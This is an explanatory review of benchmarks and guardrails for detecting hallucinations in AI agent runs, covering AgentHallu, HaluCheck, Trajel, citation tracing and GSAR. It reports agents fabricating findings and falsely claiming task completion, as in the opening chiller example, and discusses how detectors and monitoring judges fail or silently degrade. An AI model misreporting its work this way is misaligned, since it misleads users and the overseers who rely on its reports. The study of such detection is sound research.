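Badave and colleagues give an example from a simulated industrial site. A user asked a group of agents whether the water flow in a chiller (a cooling machine) had shown anomalies in a certain week. One agent downloaded the right sensor data. The anomaly-detection tool then returned nothing, but a summarising agent still reported anomalies. The answer names the right chiller and week, so a person who reads only the answer has no reason to doubt it. It would even pass a test with a known solution if the flow really had been anomalous that week.

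In the dataset, reviewers found 70 faults in actions, 58 in responses, 40 in the agents' written reasoning and 11 in observations. About two thirds of the faults were outside the responses.

### The earliest step worth correcting

In *AgentHallu*, Liu and colleagues define the responsible step by asking what would have happened without the error. Let y(τ) be the answer that the trajectory τ produced and y* the right answer. Let τ⁽ᵗ⁾ be the same run with step t corrected and every later step redone. The responsible step is

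t* = min { t : y(τ) ≠ y* and y(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = y* },

which is the earliest step whose correction makes the final answer right.

Suppose a teacher from another town asks an agent how much it would cost to take 20 pupils to the Harbour Museum with one guided tour. Entry costs €4 per pupil and the tour costs €50, so the right answer is €130.

| Step | What the agent does | Does correcting it give €130? |
|---:|---|---|
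| 1 | Plans to add the entry fees and the tour | No, it was already right |
| 2 | Reads the entry price as €4 | No, it was already right |
| 3 | Reads the tour price as €60 | Yes |
| 4 | Calculates 20 × 4 + 60 = 140 | Yes, with the true prices |
| 5 | Reports €140 | Yes, with the true total |

Any one of three corrections would make the answer correct, and the definition picks the earliest, at step 3. Without the rule that picks the earliest, the calculator would also count as at fault, even though it added its inputs correctly.

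The definition assumes that the rest of the run follows predictably from the corrected step. If the model reads the tour price correctly on a second attempt, rerunning from step 2 would give €130 even though step 2 was never wrong. Liu and colleagues' annotators avoided this problem by reading the run to find the source of the error, but this makes the label a matter of judgment.

Two independent errors are a bigger problem for the definition. Suppose the agent also misreads the entry price as €5 in step 2, so it reports €160. Correcting step 2 alone gives €140 and correcting step 3 alone gives €150, so neither correction satisfies the definition. The earliest correction that does is at step 4, where someone could write in both true prices. The error is therefore attributed to step 4, even though that step made no mistake of its own. If a correct step 4 means only correct arithmetic on the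 prices it received, the error is attributed to step 5 instead.

When a run has several errors, Liu and colleagues say to blame the first, which here is step 2. That is sensible, but the formula doesn't give that result. Repairing only step 2 would also leave the total wrong, so a useful report on this run would have to list both misreadings.

### AgentHallu's runs and scores

The *AgentHallu* benchmark, from January 2026, contains 693 runs, of which 443 ended in a wrong answer. The runs came from seven agent frameworks, mostly using GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, on questions from existing tests of general knowledge, science, mathematics, assistant tasks and tool use. The average run has 7.6 steps. The benchmark divides its five categories of hallucination into 14 sub-categories. Retrieval errors, for example, include a badly worded query, a factually wrong page and a summary that misrepresents the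 page.

Ten annotators with graduate-level training in AI labelled the runs. Before discussing their disagreements, they agreed on whether a run was hallucinated in 98.9% of cases, on the category in 81.9% and on the responsible step in 77.9%. The first figure is unsurprising, since they only had to compare the agent's answer with the correct one they were given. The other two may be somewhat inflated, because the annotators were checking faults that language models had suggested. For the assistant tasks, agreement on the step was only 69.2%.

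Thirteen models were then tested on finding the step. The table shows how often the five proprietary models succeeded, as a percentage of the hallucinated runs.

| Model | All | Planning | Retrieval | Reasoning | Human interaction | Tool use |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1 | 25.4 | 45.1 | 64.4 | 50.7 | 14.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.3 | 20.9 | 42.7 | 54.2 | 43.8 | 15.5 |
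| GPT-5 mini | 35.0 | 29.9 | 28.1 | 53.4 | 61.6 | 3.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33.4 | 26.9 | 30.5 | 44.9 | 43.8 | 19.4 |
| GPT-5 | 32.7 | 31.3 | 26.8 | 57.6 | 39.7 | 4.9 |
| Average of the five | 35.7 | 26.9 | 34.6 | 54.9 | 47.9 | 11.6 |
| Random guessing | 8.7 | 9.6 | 8.8 | 10.3 | 7.4 | 7.2 |

The 11.6% for tool use in the paper's abstract is the average of all five models, but the abstract presents it as if it belonged to the best model, which scored 41.1%. On tool use, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 14.6% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest, at 19.4%.

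Both GPT-5 models did worse than chance on tool use. One likely reason is that they judged many of these runs to be sound, which counts as failing to find the step. When an agent leaves out a required call, there is no false sentence for a judge to flag. Missing calls can't fully explain the poor results, because models also did poorly on wrong arguments, which are visible in the call.

The faulty step was harder to find in longer runs. GPT-5 found it in 40.3% of runs with up to five steps, but in only 23.9% of runs with eleven or more. Showing the run one step at a time, and stopping as soon as the model reported a fault, raised GPT-5's overall score from 32.7% to 42.7%, slightly above Gemini's 41.1% with the ordinary prompt. It also more than tripled the amount of text GPT-5 processed. The same change raised DeepSeek-V3.1's score from 19.0% to 35.9%, so much of the difficulty seems to come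 from reading the whole run at once. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence of how well current models would do.

### What removing the easy runs did to the scores

Before annotation, Liu and colleagues had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-32B judge each run and name the responsible step. They then discarded every run on which all four fully agreed, to keep the difficult ones. All four models were later among the 13 tested.

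This filter can greatly lower a score. Suppose a model finds the right step in 700 of 1,000 faulty runs, or 70%, and the four judges agree on the right step in 500 of those 700. Discarding the 500 leaves the model with 200 out of 500, or 40%. A model that scores near 41% could therefore do much better on ordinary runs. The filter also discarded runs on which all four judges made the same mistake, which tends to raise scores, but such runs were probably rarer.

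The filter also puts the four judges at a disadvantage. When they disagree about a run, at least one of them must be wrong, so their average on the remaining runs can't exceed 75% if they repeat their original verdicts. Their actual average was 28.5%, far below that, so the loss of easy runs probably matters more. Still, because GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had no part in the filter, it isn't safe to rank GPT-5 below them. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first despite the filter, but it had also drafted some of the worked solutions behind the annotators' suggestions.

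The filter also weakens a comparison that Liu and colleagues use to show how hard agent runs are. In judging whether an item was hallucinated, three models scored about 18 F1 points lower on *AgentHallu* than on three older datasets of single answers. Longer runs may explain some of that gap, but the older datasets still included the items on which these judges agreed.

### HaluCheck and its planted errors

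HaluCheck, a benchmark by Qiu and colleagues from November 2026, contains about 42,000 pairs of sound and faulty items in English and Chinese, divided between factual texts and agent runs. Qiu and colleagues planted the errors themselves, so they didn't need annotators to find them.

The agent runs began as real trajectories from five public collections. A language model altered one turn in each, introducing an unsupported premise in the plan, a wrong tool or argument, or a misreading of a tool's result. In one case, a database returned an author's ID as 5 and the altered turn reported 8. After each alteration, the model rewrote the later turns to fit. An altered run entered the dataset only if three open models each rated it highly.

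People checked 100 items from each part. The planted error was valid in 92.2% of the English agent runs, 84.1% of the Chinese agent runs and about 98% of the factual texts. Roughly one Chinese run in six therefore had a faulty label.

Fourteen models judged a balanced selection and could answer "uncertain" for half a point, so guessing or always answering "uncertain" scores 50%. On texts about real people, places and things, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate, at about 84% in Chinese and 85% in English. Agent runs were harder to judge. The table shows how accurately selected models judged whether a run was faulty and how often they named the first faulty turn.

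| Model | English, faulty or not (%) | English, first faulty turn (%) | Chinese, faulty or not (%) | Chinese, first faulty turn (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.36 | 73.31 | 50.45 | 57.09 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.28 | 76.16 | 64.55 | 54.93 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 66.93 | 69.64 | 46.05 | 68.07 |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.55 | 65.29 | 54.90 | 61.08 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 65.80 | 71.83 | 50.00 | 50.10 |

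On the Chinese runs, only Gemini 3.1 Pro was clearly better than guessing. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored exactly 50%, which is what a model would score by flagging every run. Invalid labels alone can't account for scores this low.

The figures for finding the first faulty turn count only the faulty runs that a model had already flagged, so they can't be compared directly with *AgentHallu*'s much lower 41.1%. If a model flags 80% of faulty runs and names the right turn in 76% of those, it finds the error in 61% of all faulty runs, which is the figure *AgentHallu* would report. Counting only flagged runs also explains how Qwen3-30B-A3B could have the best turn-finding score in Chinese while doing worse than chance at telling faulty runs from sound ones.

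In the paper's breakdown by difficulty, the models' average accuracy at finding the first faulty turn falls from 56.0% for obvious errors to 45.4% for subtle ones. These figures are lower than the averages in the main results, which are about 70% in English and 57% in Chinese. Counting every faulty run in the breakdown would explain the difference. In that breakdown, planning errors were the hardest to trace, at 45.5%, compared with about 51% for tool use and for misread results. In *AgentHallu*, tool use was by far the hardest. The two benchmarks define tool-use errors differently, as HaluCheck's planted tool errors don't include failing to make a necessary call.

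### Thinking, search and fine-tuning

Qiu and colleagues tried three ways to improve the detectors, including reasoning and web search. Letting five Qwen3 models reason before they answered helped them locate and correct errors in factual texts, but it also made them more likely to give a firm verdict on people and places that did not exist. Web search helped more, especially with the weaker models, though these could still do worse than the best models without search. These gains were reported for texts, where detectors often lack a fact that a search can supply. A search engine has no record of what a tool returned in a private run. In *AgentHallu*, reasoning only raised Qwen3-32B's score for finding the step where the agent went wrong from 21.2% to 23.5%.

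Fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task) improved two Qwen3 models on HaluCheck's test items. On other benchmarks, the models improved on Chinese texts but got worse on English texts and on the runs in *AgentHallu*. The training apparently improved detection of HaluCheck's planted errors more than detection of errors in general.

Planted errors seem to be a good substitute for natural ones in factual texts. Models that were accurate on HaluCheck were also accurate on natural hallucinations, with correlations of 0.87 in Chinese and 0.95 in English. For English agent runs, the correlation between accuracy on HaluCheck and on *AgentHallu* was only 0.17, while the correlation for recall was 0.87. Models that flag a lot in one benchmark evidently flag a lot in the other, whether or not they are right. Qiu and colleagues describe the correlations as strong overall, but choosing an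 agent checker by its HaluCheck accuracy gives a developer little assurance that it will do better on real mistakes.

### Simple signals in industrial runs

The chiller case comes from Trajel, a dataset by Badave and colleagues of 225 runs on 42 industrial tasks. Reviewers found hallucinations in 68.3% of the runs, and nearly half of those runs contained more than one type. A false claim of completion often came with an invented finding, as in the chiller report. A single hallucination label or a single responsible step describes such a run poorly.

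An LLM judge agreed with the reviewers in 78.6% of cases on whether a run was hallucinated. Both considered 141 runs hallucinated, and a yes-or-no score would count the judge as correct on all of them. But the judge named the same set of hallucination types as the reviewers in only 58.2% of those runs, and it missed the logical error in 15 of the 19 that contained one.

Badave and colleagues also trained three classifiers on the runs. The best, an entailment model that compared each step with the steps before it, had an AUROC of 0.689. They then examined five yes-or-no signals of run quality: whether the agents completed the task, retrieved the right data, verified the result, worked in the right order, and gave clear and justified reasoning. The reasoning signal alone had an AUROC of 0.908. Of the runs without clear and justified reasoning, 94.3% were hallucinated, compared with 9.1% of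 the runs with it.

The paper concludes that lightweight monitors could do better than trained classifiers. Whether that follows depends on who or what produced the signals. Badave and colleagues describe them as flags that AssetOpsBench, the framework that ran the agents, sets at the end of a run, but don't specify whether a rule, a person or a language model decides. Software can log that a tool returned nothing, but a person or a language model must have read the run and judged whether the reasoning was clear and justified.

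In that case, the 0.908 measures how well one assessment of a run predicts another. The two assessments also overlap, because task completion is one of the signals and the paper counts falsely claiming to have finished a task as a type of hallucination. An assessor who had the expected answer would have had an even easier job. The signals may still be useful, but producing them may take as much effort as running a good judge.

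The classifiers were also a weak baseline because they had so few runs to learn from. The LLM judge is a better comparison. It flagged 141 of 153 hallucinated runs and passed 35 of 71 sound ones, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.71, so the clarity signal did much better than the judge too. A new set of runs, with a documented procedure for setting the flags, would show whether that advantage is real. Even then, flags that arrive at the end of a run could hold back an answer but not a tool call, and they wouldn't show the developer which step to fix.

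### Tracing a bad citation to one agent

When several agents share a job, a developer may care more about which agent to fix than about which step went wrong. *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, a study from August 2026, traces citation errors through three open-source research systems. In each system, searcher agents condense web pages, researcher agents write notes from the results, and an orchestrator assembles the final report.

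The trace starts from a sentence in the report that its citations do not support. An LLM compares the sentence with what the orchestrator received, and looks for four kinds of error:

- The inputs do not support the sentence (a hallucination).
- The sentence relies on input that had no citation.
- The sentence has no citation, although its input did.
- The sentence has some of the citations it needs but not all.

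If the trace finds none of these, it moves back to the agent that supplied the supporting passage and repeats the test, stopping at the first agent that fails.

Because the trace runs backwards, it finds the last agent to make a mistake, whereas *AgentHallu*'s rule picks the earliest. Suppose a searcher invents a price, a researcher copies it with its citation, and the orchestrator copies it without the citation. The trace attributes the error to the orchestrator, but *AgentHallu*'s rule would attribute it to the searcher.

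The direction of the trace helps to explain one result for Nvidia's AI-Q system. For 20 research questions, the table compares each agent's share of the errors that reached the report with the error rate in a sample of that agent's sentences.

| Agent in AI-Q | Share of the report's errors (%) | Own sentences with an error (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Orchestrator | 84.7 | 30.9 |
| Researcher | 14.8 | 70.8 |
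| Searcher, summaries of several pages | 0.4 | 62.0 |

The researcher made mistakes more than twice as often as the orchestrator, but far fewer of the report's errors were traced to it. Much of its faulty text may never have reached the report, and where it did, the trace would have stopped at any new mistake the orchestrator made. About 31% of the report's errors were hallucinations, and the rest concerned citations. In TrajectoryKit, which runs a small open model in every role, all the errors were traced to the orchestrator and 95% were hallucinations.

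Human annotators checked the method on 50 sentences from AI-Q. Its labels matched theirs for 76% of the sentences (kappa 0.62), and it picked out the same supporting passages for 75% of the relevant ones. Tracing an error back through several agents requires every one of these judgments to be right, so attributing an error to the orchestrator is more reliable than attributing it to an agent further back.

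The researchers used the two columns of figures to choose two repairs, which they tested separately on 50 questions. The orchestrator's errors mostly concerned citations, so they told it not to use uncited information. The researcher agent's notes were very unreliable, so they gave the orchestrator the original page excerpts instead. Each repair raised the share of claims supported by their citations from 64.5% to nearly 70% and barely changed the reports' overall quality. The standard errors are three to four points, so the improvement could be due to chance. The excerpts also raised the precision of the citations from 87.6% to 94.1%, which is somewhat stronger evidence for bypassing the notes, even though only a seventh of the blame had been traced to the researcher agent.

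## What detector scores mean for a working guardrail

Developers often choose a detector by its published score, but these scores are frequently not comparable. Even a trustworthy score doesn't show how many of a guardrail's flags will be correct, or what the guardrail should do after it flags an output.

### What goes into a score

Belikova and Rykov write the score of a detector d on a benchmark B as

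S(d; B) = average of μ(Π(d(x, y, E)), ℓ),

where the average runs over the benchmark's test cases. Each case has a request x, an output y, some evidence E and a correct label ℓ. The function Π converts the detector's result into the form of the labels, for example by failing a whole answer when one claim fails, and the metric μ scores the match. Only d belongs to the detector. Whoever builds or runs the benchmark chooses the rest, so one detector can have very different scores on two benchmarks.

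One of these choices is where the outputs come from. Some designers collect errors that models make in ordinary tasks. Others provoke errors. PsiloQA withholds the text a model needs to answer, and HaluEval-Wild selects user questions that are likely to cause failures. A third group inserts errors into sound outputs. Inserted errors have fairly reliable labels because the designers know what they changed, but the mix of errors reflects their procedure and not what agents get wrong. In HaluCheck, accuracy on inserted errors in agent runs barely predicted accuracy on natural ones. A sample of natural errors can be unrepresentative too. AgentHallu, for example, discarded the runs that four judges found easy.

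Test designers also decide what counts as an error. *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak and colleagues, 2025), a study of how researchers label answers, counts a refusal to answer as a hallucination. Li and colleagues exclude refusals from their benchmark, OpenHalDet. A cautious model's refusals therefore raise the defect rate in the first test but are not counted in the second.

### One set of marks scored in several ways

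The unit and the metric can matter even more. To show this, Belikova and Rykov took 154 English outputs from Mu-SHROOM, a dataset in which several people marked the hallucinated passages in each text. They treated one person's marks as a detector's predictions and scored them against everyone else's.

Suppose one person marks "210" as the error in "The trial enrolled 210 adults", and the reference annotation is "210 adults". A metric that requires identical boundaries gives 0. Character overlap gives 0.3, because the two marks share 3 of 10 characters. Span Coverage F1, which Belikova and Rykov propose, gives 1 because the shorter mark lies inside the longer one.

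| Metric | Reference: characters most others marked | Reference: characters anyone else marked |
|---|---:|---:|
| Exact span F1 | 0.288 | 0.071 |
| Character overlap | 0.561 | 0.462 |
| Character F1 | 0.653 | 0.568 |
| Span Coverage F1 | 0.410 | 0.750 |

Against the broader reference, the same human marks score 0.071 or 0.750. A detector with an exact-span score of 0.07 might therefore do this task about as well as a person, but a reader can't tell without a human score for comparison.

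Exact matching can understate a detector's performance because it penalises harmless differences in where people start and stop marking. Span Coverage F1 can overstate it and is easy to exploit. A detector that marked a single character inside each faulty passage would score a perfect 1.000, although its character overlap would be 0.031. Belikova and Rykov recommend reporting both kinds of metric.

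### Labels based on shared words

Many studies of question answering label answers automatically by comparing them with a short reference answer. A common method is ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. It then calculates an F1 from the share of each text that this sequence covers. Researchers often label an answer as a hallucination if its F1 is below 0.3.

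If the reference is one word and a correct answer has n words, the score is 2/(n + 1). For the reference "1911", the answer "The Harbour Museum first opened its doors in 1911" scores 0.2, so the method labels it a hallucination. Any correct answer of six or more words would also fail. But if the reference is "12 October 2026", the wrong answer "13 October 2026" scores 0.67 and passes.

Janiak and colleagues measured how much this affects detectors' scores. One detector uses perplexity, which is higher when the model assigned lower probability to the words of its answer. On Mistral 7B's answers to real Google queries, its AUROC was 0.852 with ROUGE-L labels and 0.584 with labels from GPT-4o-mini. The paper reports this as a 45.9% drop because it divides the difference by the lower score, but relative to the original score the drop is about 31%. With Llama 3.1 8B, however, the average AUROC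 of perplexity and semantic entropy rose slightly under the GPT-4o-mini labels.

Length explains part of the inflation. ROUGE-L penalises long answers, and some detectors also give them higher risk scores. The correlation between answer length and EigenScore, the score the detector INSIDE uses, was 0.89 on Mistral's answers. Such a detector's scores match the ROUGE-L labels on long answers whether or not the answers are wrong. When the researchers repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers four times, without changing the content, the AUROC on the Google queries rose from 0.852 to 0.964.

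Length alone was also a useful signal, since wrong answers tended to be longer. With GPT-4o-mini's labels and a few sample answers in the prompt, the average length of Mistral's repeated answers had an AUROC of 0.713, compared with 0.732 for semantic entropy and 0.694 for EigenScore. Every comparison should include length as a baseline, because a new detector that can't beat it adds little.

Three people assessed 200 of Mistral's answers to check the labels. ROUGE-L and GPT-4o-mini each flagged 95.7% of the wrong answers, but only 40.1% of ROUGE-L's flags were correct, compared with 73.6% of GPT-4o-mini's. The researchers chose the sample to include cases where the two methods disagreed, so these percentages don't apply to ordinary answers.

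### Labels made by models

An LLM judge improves on word overlap only if it applies the intended definition of hallucination. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) compared automated labels with human labels on 900 answers from three small models. The human annotators marked an answer as hallucinated if it contradicted the reference or contained a false specific claim, but they accepted additional details that were true.

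The researchers gave LLM judges different instructions. One in effect required the reference to support everything in the answer. Another required the judge to assess factual correctness without confusing a missing detail with a contradicted one. The table shows the results for Mistral 7B's 300 answers, of which the annotator considered 153 hallucinated and 147 sound.

| Labelling method | Sound answers flagged | Hallucinated answers missed | Kappa with the annotator |
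|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4, support from the reference | 144 | 0 | 0.021 |
| GPT-5.4, factual correctness | 40 | 17 | 0.619 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, support from the reference | 28 | 18 | 0.693 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, factual correctness | 24 | 20 | 0.706 |
| Entailment classifier | 138 | 2 | 0.049 |
| ROUGE-L, best threshold | 6 | 83 | 0.412 |

With the first instruction, GPT-5.4 labelled 297 of the 300 answers as hallucinated. It may have applied the instruction more literally than Claude did, rather than judged poorly, because a reference of a few words supports very little of a longer answer. A benchmark with these labels would still be almost useless for measuring factual errors, since only three answers would be labelled as sound.

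ROUGE-L made the opposite mistake here because the best threshold for these long answers was 0.03. If the reference is one word, a reply of up to 65 words then passes as long as it contains that word.

The human labels are also imperfect. One annotator labelled all 900 answers and a second independently labelled 300 of them; their agreement had a kappa of 0.81. The answers came from small models and had short references, so the size of the effect may differ for an agent's report. Valjakka and colleagues recommend checking any automated labeller against a small set of human labels based on the intended definition. Human labels based on a different definition would not reveal the problem.

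### The same detectors on different tasks

OpenHalDet removes many of these differences, because Li and colleagues ran every detector on the same stored answers, with the same labels and metric. The table shows which detector had the highest AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B on each type of task, and how that detector did on Qwen3 14B.

| Task | Best on Llama 3.1 8B | Same detector on Qwen3 14B | Best on Qwen3 14B |
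|---|---|---:|---|
| Question answering | PRISM, 0.82 | 0.71 | MIND, 0.78 |
| Answers from retrieved documents | PRISM, 0.80 | 0.69 | MIND, 0.84 |
| Summaries | PRISM, 0.68 | 0.67 | PRISM, 0.67 |
| Mathematics | MIND, 0.84 | 0.79 | LN-Entropy, 0.83 |
| Science | PRISM, 0.81 | 0.72 | MIND, 0.81 |
| Code | EigenScore, 0.72 | 0.54 | SEP, 0.69 |
| Tool calls | SAPLMA, 0.93 | 0.88 | SAPLMA, 0.88 |
| Multilingual questions | SelfCheckGPT, 0.74 | 0.53 | MIND, 0.75 |

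LN-Entropy measures uncertainty across several answers and adjusts for their length. SEP is a probe that predicts semantic entropy from activations. The SelfCheckGPT result is for a version that compares answers by similarity of meaning instead of entailment.

The best detector for code on one model did about as well as guessing on the other. Chance may account for some of these differences, because the researchers used one random seed and held out only a fifth of each dataset for testing. Picking the best of 16 results also tends to overstate how well that detector works.

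Access to a model's internals did not reliably help. On Llama 3.2 3B, detectors that read activations, detectors that use word probabilities and detectors that use only text each averaged an AUROC of 0.66. Some individual probes did far better, but several weak ones lowered the average. A developer would probably learn more from a few hundred labelled outputs of their own agent than from any of these rankings.

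### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a detector catches 90% of defective claims and flags 10% of sound ones. Suppose also that an agent writes 1,000 claims, of which 50 are defective. The detector catches 45 of those, but it also flags 95 of the 950 sound claims. Only 45 of its 140 flags, or 32%, are right.

In general, if π is the base rate, r the recall and f the share of sound claims wrongly flagged, then

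precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π)).

The table applies this formula to the same detector at several base rates.

| Defective claims per 1,000 | Caught | Sound claims flagged | Flags that are right | Passed claims that are defective |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 9 | 99 | 8% | 0.1% |
| 50 | 45 | 95 | 32% | 0.6% |
| 200 | 180 | 80 | 69% | 2.7% |
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 90% | 10.0% |

This detector would have a precision of 90% on a benchmark where half the items are defective, but it would look unreliable to someone reviewing an agent that is wrong 5% of the time. Its AUROC would be the same in both settings. Accuracy would be misleading too. At a 5% base rate, the detector would classify 90% of claims correctly, while a detector that flagged nothing would classify 95% correctly.

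The detector may still be worth using, because at that base rate it lowers the share of defective claims from 5% before checking to 0.6% among the claims that pass. In practice, recall may fall along with the base rate, since the errors left in a better agent's output are probably harder to detect.

False alarms add up over a long report. With a false-alarm rate of 5% per claim and independent errors, 64% of sound 20-claim reports get at least one flag, compared with 40% of sound ten-claim reports. Fewer reports get a flag if false alarms tend to occur together, for example because the checker misreads one table. To flag no more than 5% of sound 20-claim reports when errors are independent, the detector could wrongly flag only about one sound claim in 390. GPT-5's research reports in *DeepTRACE* averaged 142 statements, and at a 5% rate with independent errors, almost every sound report of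 that length would get a flag.

### Setting a threshold

The right threshold depends on what the two kinds of mistake cost. Let p be the probability that a claim is defective, M the cost of missing a defective claim and F the cost of flagging a sound one. Passing the claim costs pM on average, and flagging it costs (1 − p)F. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

p > F / (F + M).

If a wrong opening time would waste an hour of the teacher's day and a needless check takes three minutes, M is 20 times F. The guardrail should then flag the claim whenever the chance of an error exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5%. A mistake about the museum's founding date might do no more harm than a needless check, which would put the threshold at 50%.

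This rule requires a real probability, and a detector's score may not be one. Suppose a developer has calibrated the score on a benchmark where half the claims are defective. In a setting where only 5% are defective, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a 5% probability that a claim is defective, and a score of 0.9 to about 32%. A developer who copies a threshold from the benchmark will flag far too many claims.

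When a detector gives only a yes-or-no verdict, the developer can compare total costs instead. The table applies the error rates of three judges from Liu, Xue and colleagues' study of decision models to 1,000 answers, 50 of them defective.

| Judge | Defective answers missed | Sound answers flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Perplexity Decider | 16 | 30 | 53% |
| Jev | 10 | 137 | 23% |
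| gpt-6-sol | 3 | 274 | 15% |

Replacing Perplexity Decider with gpt-6-sol would avoid 13 misses but add 244 false alarms. That is worthwhile only if a miss is at least 19 times as harmful as a false alarm, even before counting the higher price of running gpt-6-sol.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the guardrail does next. A needless second search wastes some time, but blocking a correct answer deprives the user of it. A guardrail can therefore search again when an answer is slightly suspect and block it only when it is highly suspect.

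The right response also depends on the verdict. If the evidence contradicts a claim, the model can revise the claim using the evidence it already has. If the evidence leaves the claim undetermined, the agent should search again, and if it finds nothing, drop the claim or say that the question is open. Asking a person makes most sense before an action that is hard to undo, such as a booking, but a reviewer who gets two false alarms for every real error may start approving everything.

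### How GSAR chooses a response

Kamelhar's GSAR, designed for groups of agents that investigate faults in computer systems, uses a weighted score of an LLM judge's verdicts to choose among three responses. The score is the weight of the grounded and complementary claims divided by the total weight, with contradicted claims counted at half their weight in the total.

A claim that matches a tool's result has a weight of 1.00, specific data 0.95, a complementary finding 0.85, the absence of something from the evidence 0.70, and an inference 0.60. Kamelhar chose these values by judgment and advises developers to adjust them using reports that people have graded. His worked example has five claims:

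| Claim | Verdict | Weight in the total |
|---|---|---:|
| Processor use on a server reached 97% at 14:02 | Grounded | 1.00 |
| Requests dropped at the same time | Grounded | 0.95 |
| A runaway background job is the likely cause | Ungrounded | 0.60 |
| A regional network fault is also plausible | Complementary | 0.85 |
| The overload was brief | Contradicted by a log | 0.30 |

The score is 2.80/3.70, or 0.76, and a model rewrites reports that score between 0.65 and 0.80. Rewriting takes one extra model call and no new evidence, while Kamelhar estimates that a new investigation costs 10 to 100 times as much. After two new investigations, the system releases the report anyway but marks it as degraded.

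Ordering the responses by cost is sensible, but a single score is a poor way to choose between them. If the rewrite removed only the guess about the background job, the score would rise to 0.90 and the report would pass with a claim that a log contradicts. Adding one more correct tool reading to the original report would raise its score to 0.81, and it would pass with both faults still in it. A separate rule against passing any contradicted claim would help, but only when the judge detected the contradiction.

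### GSAR's results and their limits

Kamelhar tested GSAR on summaries written by a model instructed to give each one at least one unsupported inference and one confident claim that went beyond the evidence. The table shows GSAR's decisions for 200 summaries with each judge.

| Judge | Pass | Rewrite | Investigate again |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | 135 | 52 | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 65 | 56 |
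| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49 | 71 | 80 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 84 | 92 |

Two thirds of these summaries passed with GPT-5.4 as the judge, and 12% passed with Opus. Some of the difference may come from the summaries, since each run seems to have generated new ones, but the thresholds don't carry over from one judge to another. Kamelhar also advises resetting them when the judge changes.

Kamelhar had no human grades, so he had Opus 4.7 grade 50 of the summaries that GPT-5.4 had judged. The rank correlation between these grades and GSAR's scores was −0.24, with a 95% interval from −0.49 to 0.02, so the scores did not indicate which summaries Opus graded as more faithful. Kamelhar says one reason is that GPT-5.4 often gave summaries credit for stating that the evidence did not mention something, even when the same summaries contained fabrications.

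On single claims the correlation was 0.53, and Opus agreed with every decision to pass or hold back a claim. But for that test Opus saw GSAR's sorting of the claims, which could have influenced its grades. When Opus was instructed to grade as an engineer would, the correlation fell to 0.25 and agreement fell to 68%.

RAGAS, a simpler method than GSAR, recognised more false claims. It asks an LLM whether each statement follows from the retrieved text, and it gave low scores to 63% of the refuted claims in a sample of 200 from FEVER. GSAR labelled 24% of the same claims as contradicted. Both methods used GPT-5.4 as the judge. The comparison is somewhat unfair to GSAR, because it could also hold back a refuted claim by labelling it ungrounded, and the 24% excludes those cases.

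Kamelhar reports that the rewriting step avoids 283 to 455 new investigations per 1,000 faulty summaries, depending on the judge. These figures are only counts of scores between 0.65 and 0.80. They do not show that rewriting fixed the summaries, so some of the avoided investigations may have been necessary.

The results also don't show how GSAR performs in use. Kamelhar, who works at Oracle, mentions a production deployment but publishes no figures from it on delays, errors added by rewriting, correct reports held back, or engineers who stopped checking for themselves. The experiments give only a rough idea of the delay. Processing 200 faulty summaries took 32 to 132 minutes, or about 10 to 40 seconds each, including the time to write them.

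During the larger experiments, a change in authentication cut off access to the judge models, and four runs silently switched to a simple rule-based judge. The outputs looked like real agreement between different models until Kamelhar found identical patterns in the logs. He recommends monitoring how often a guardrail falls back on default verdicts, since it can keep issuing scores after its judge has stopped working.
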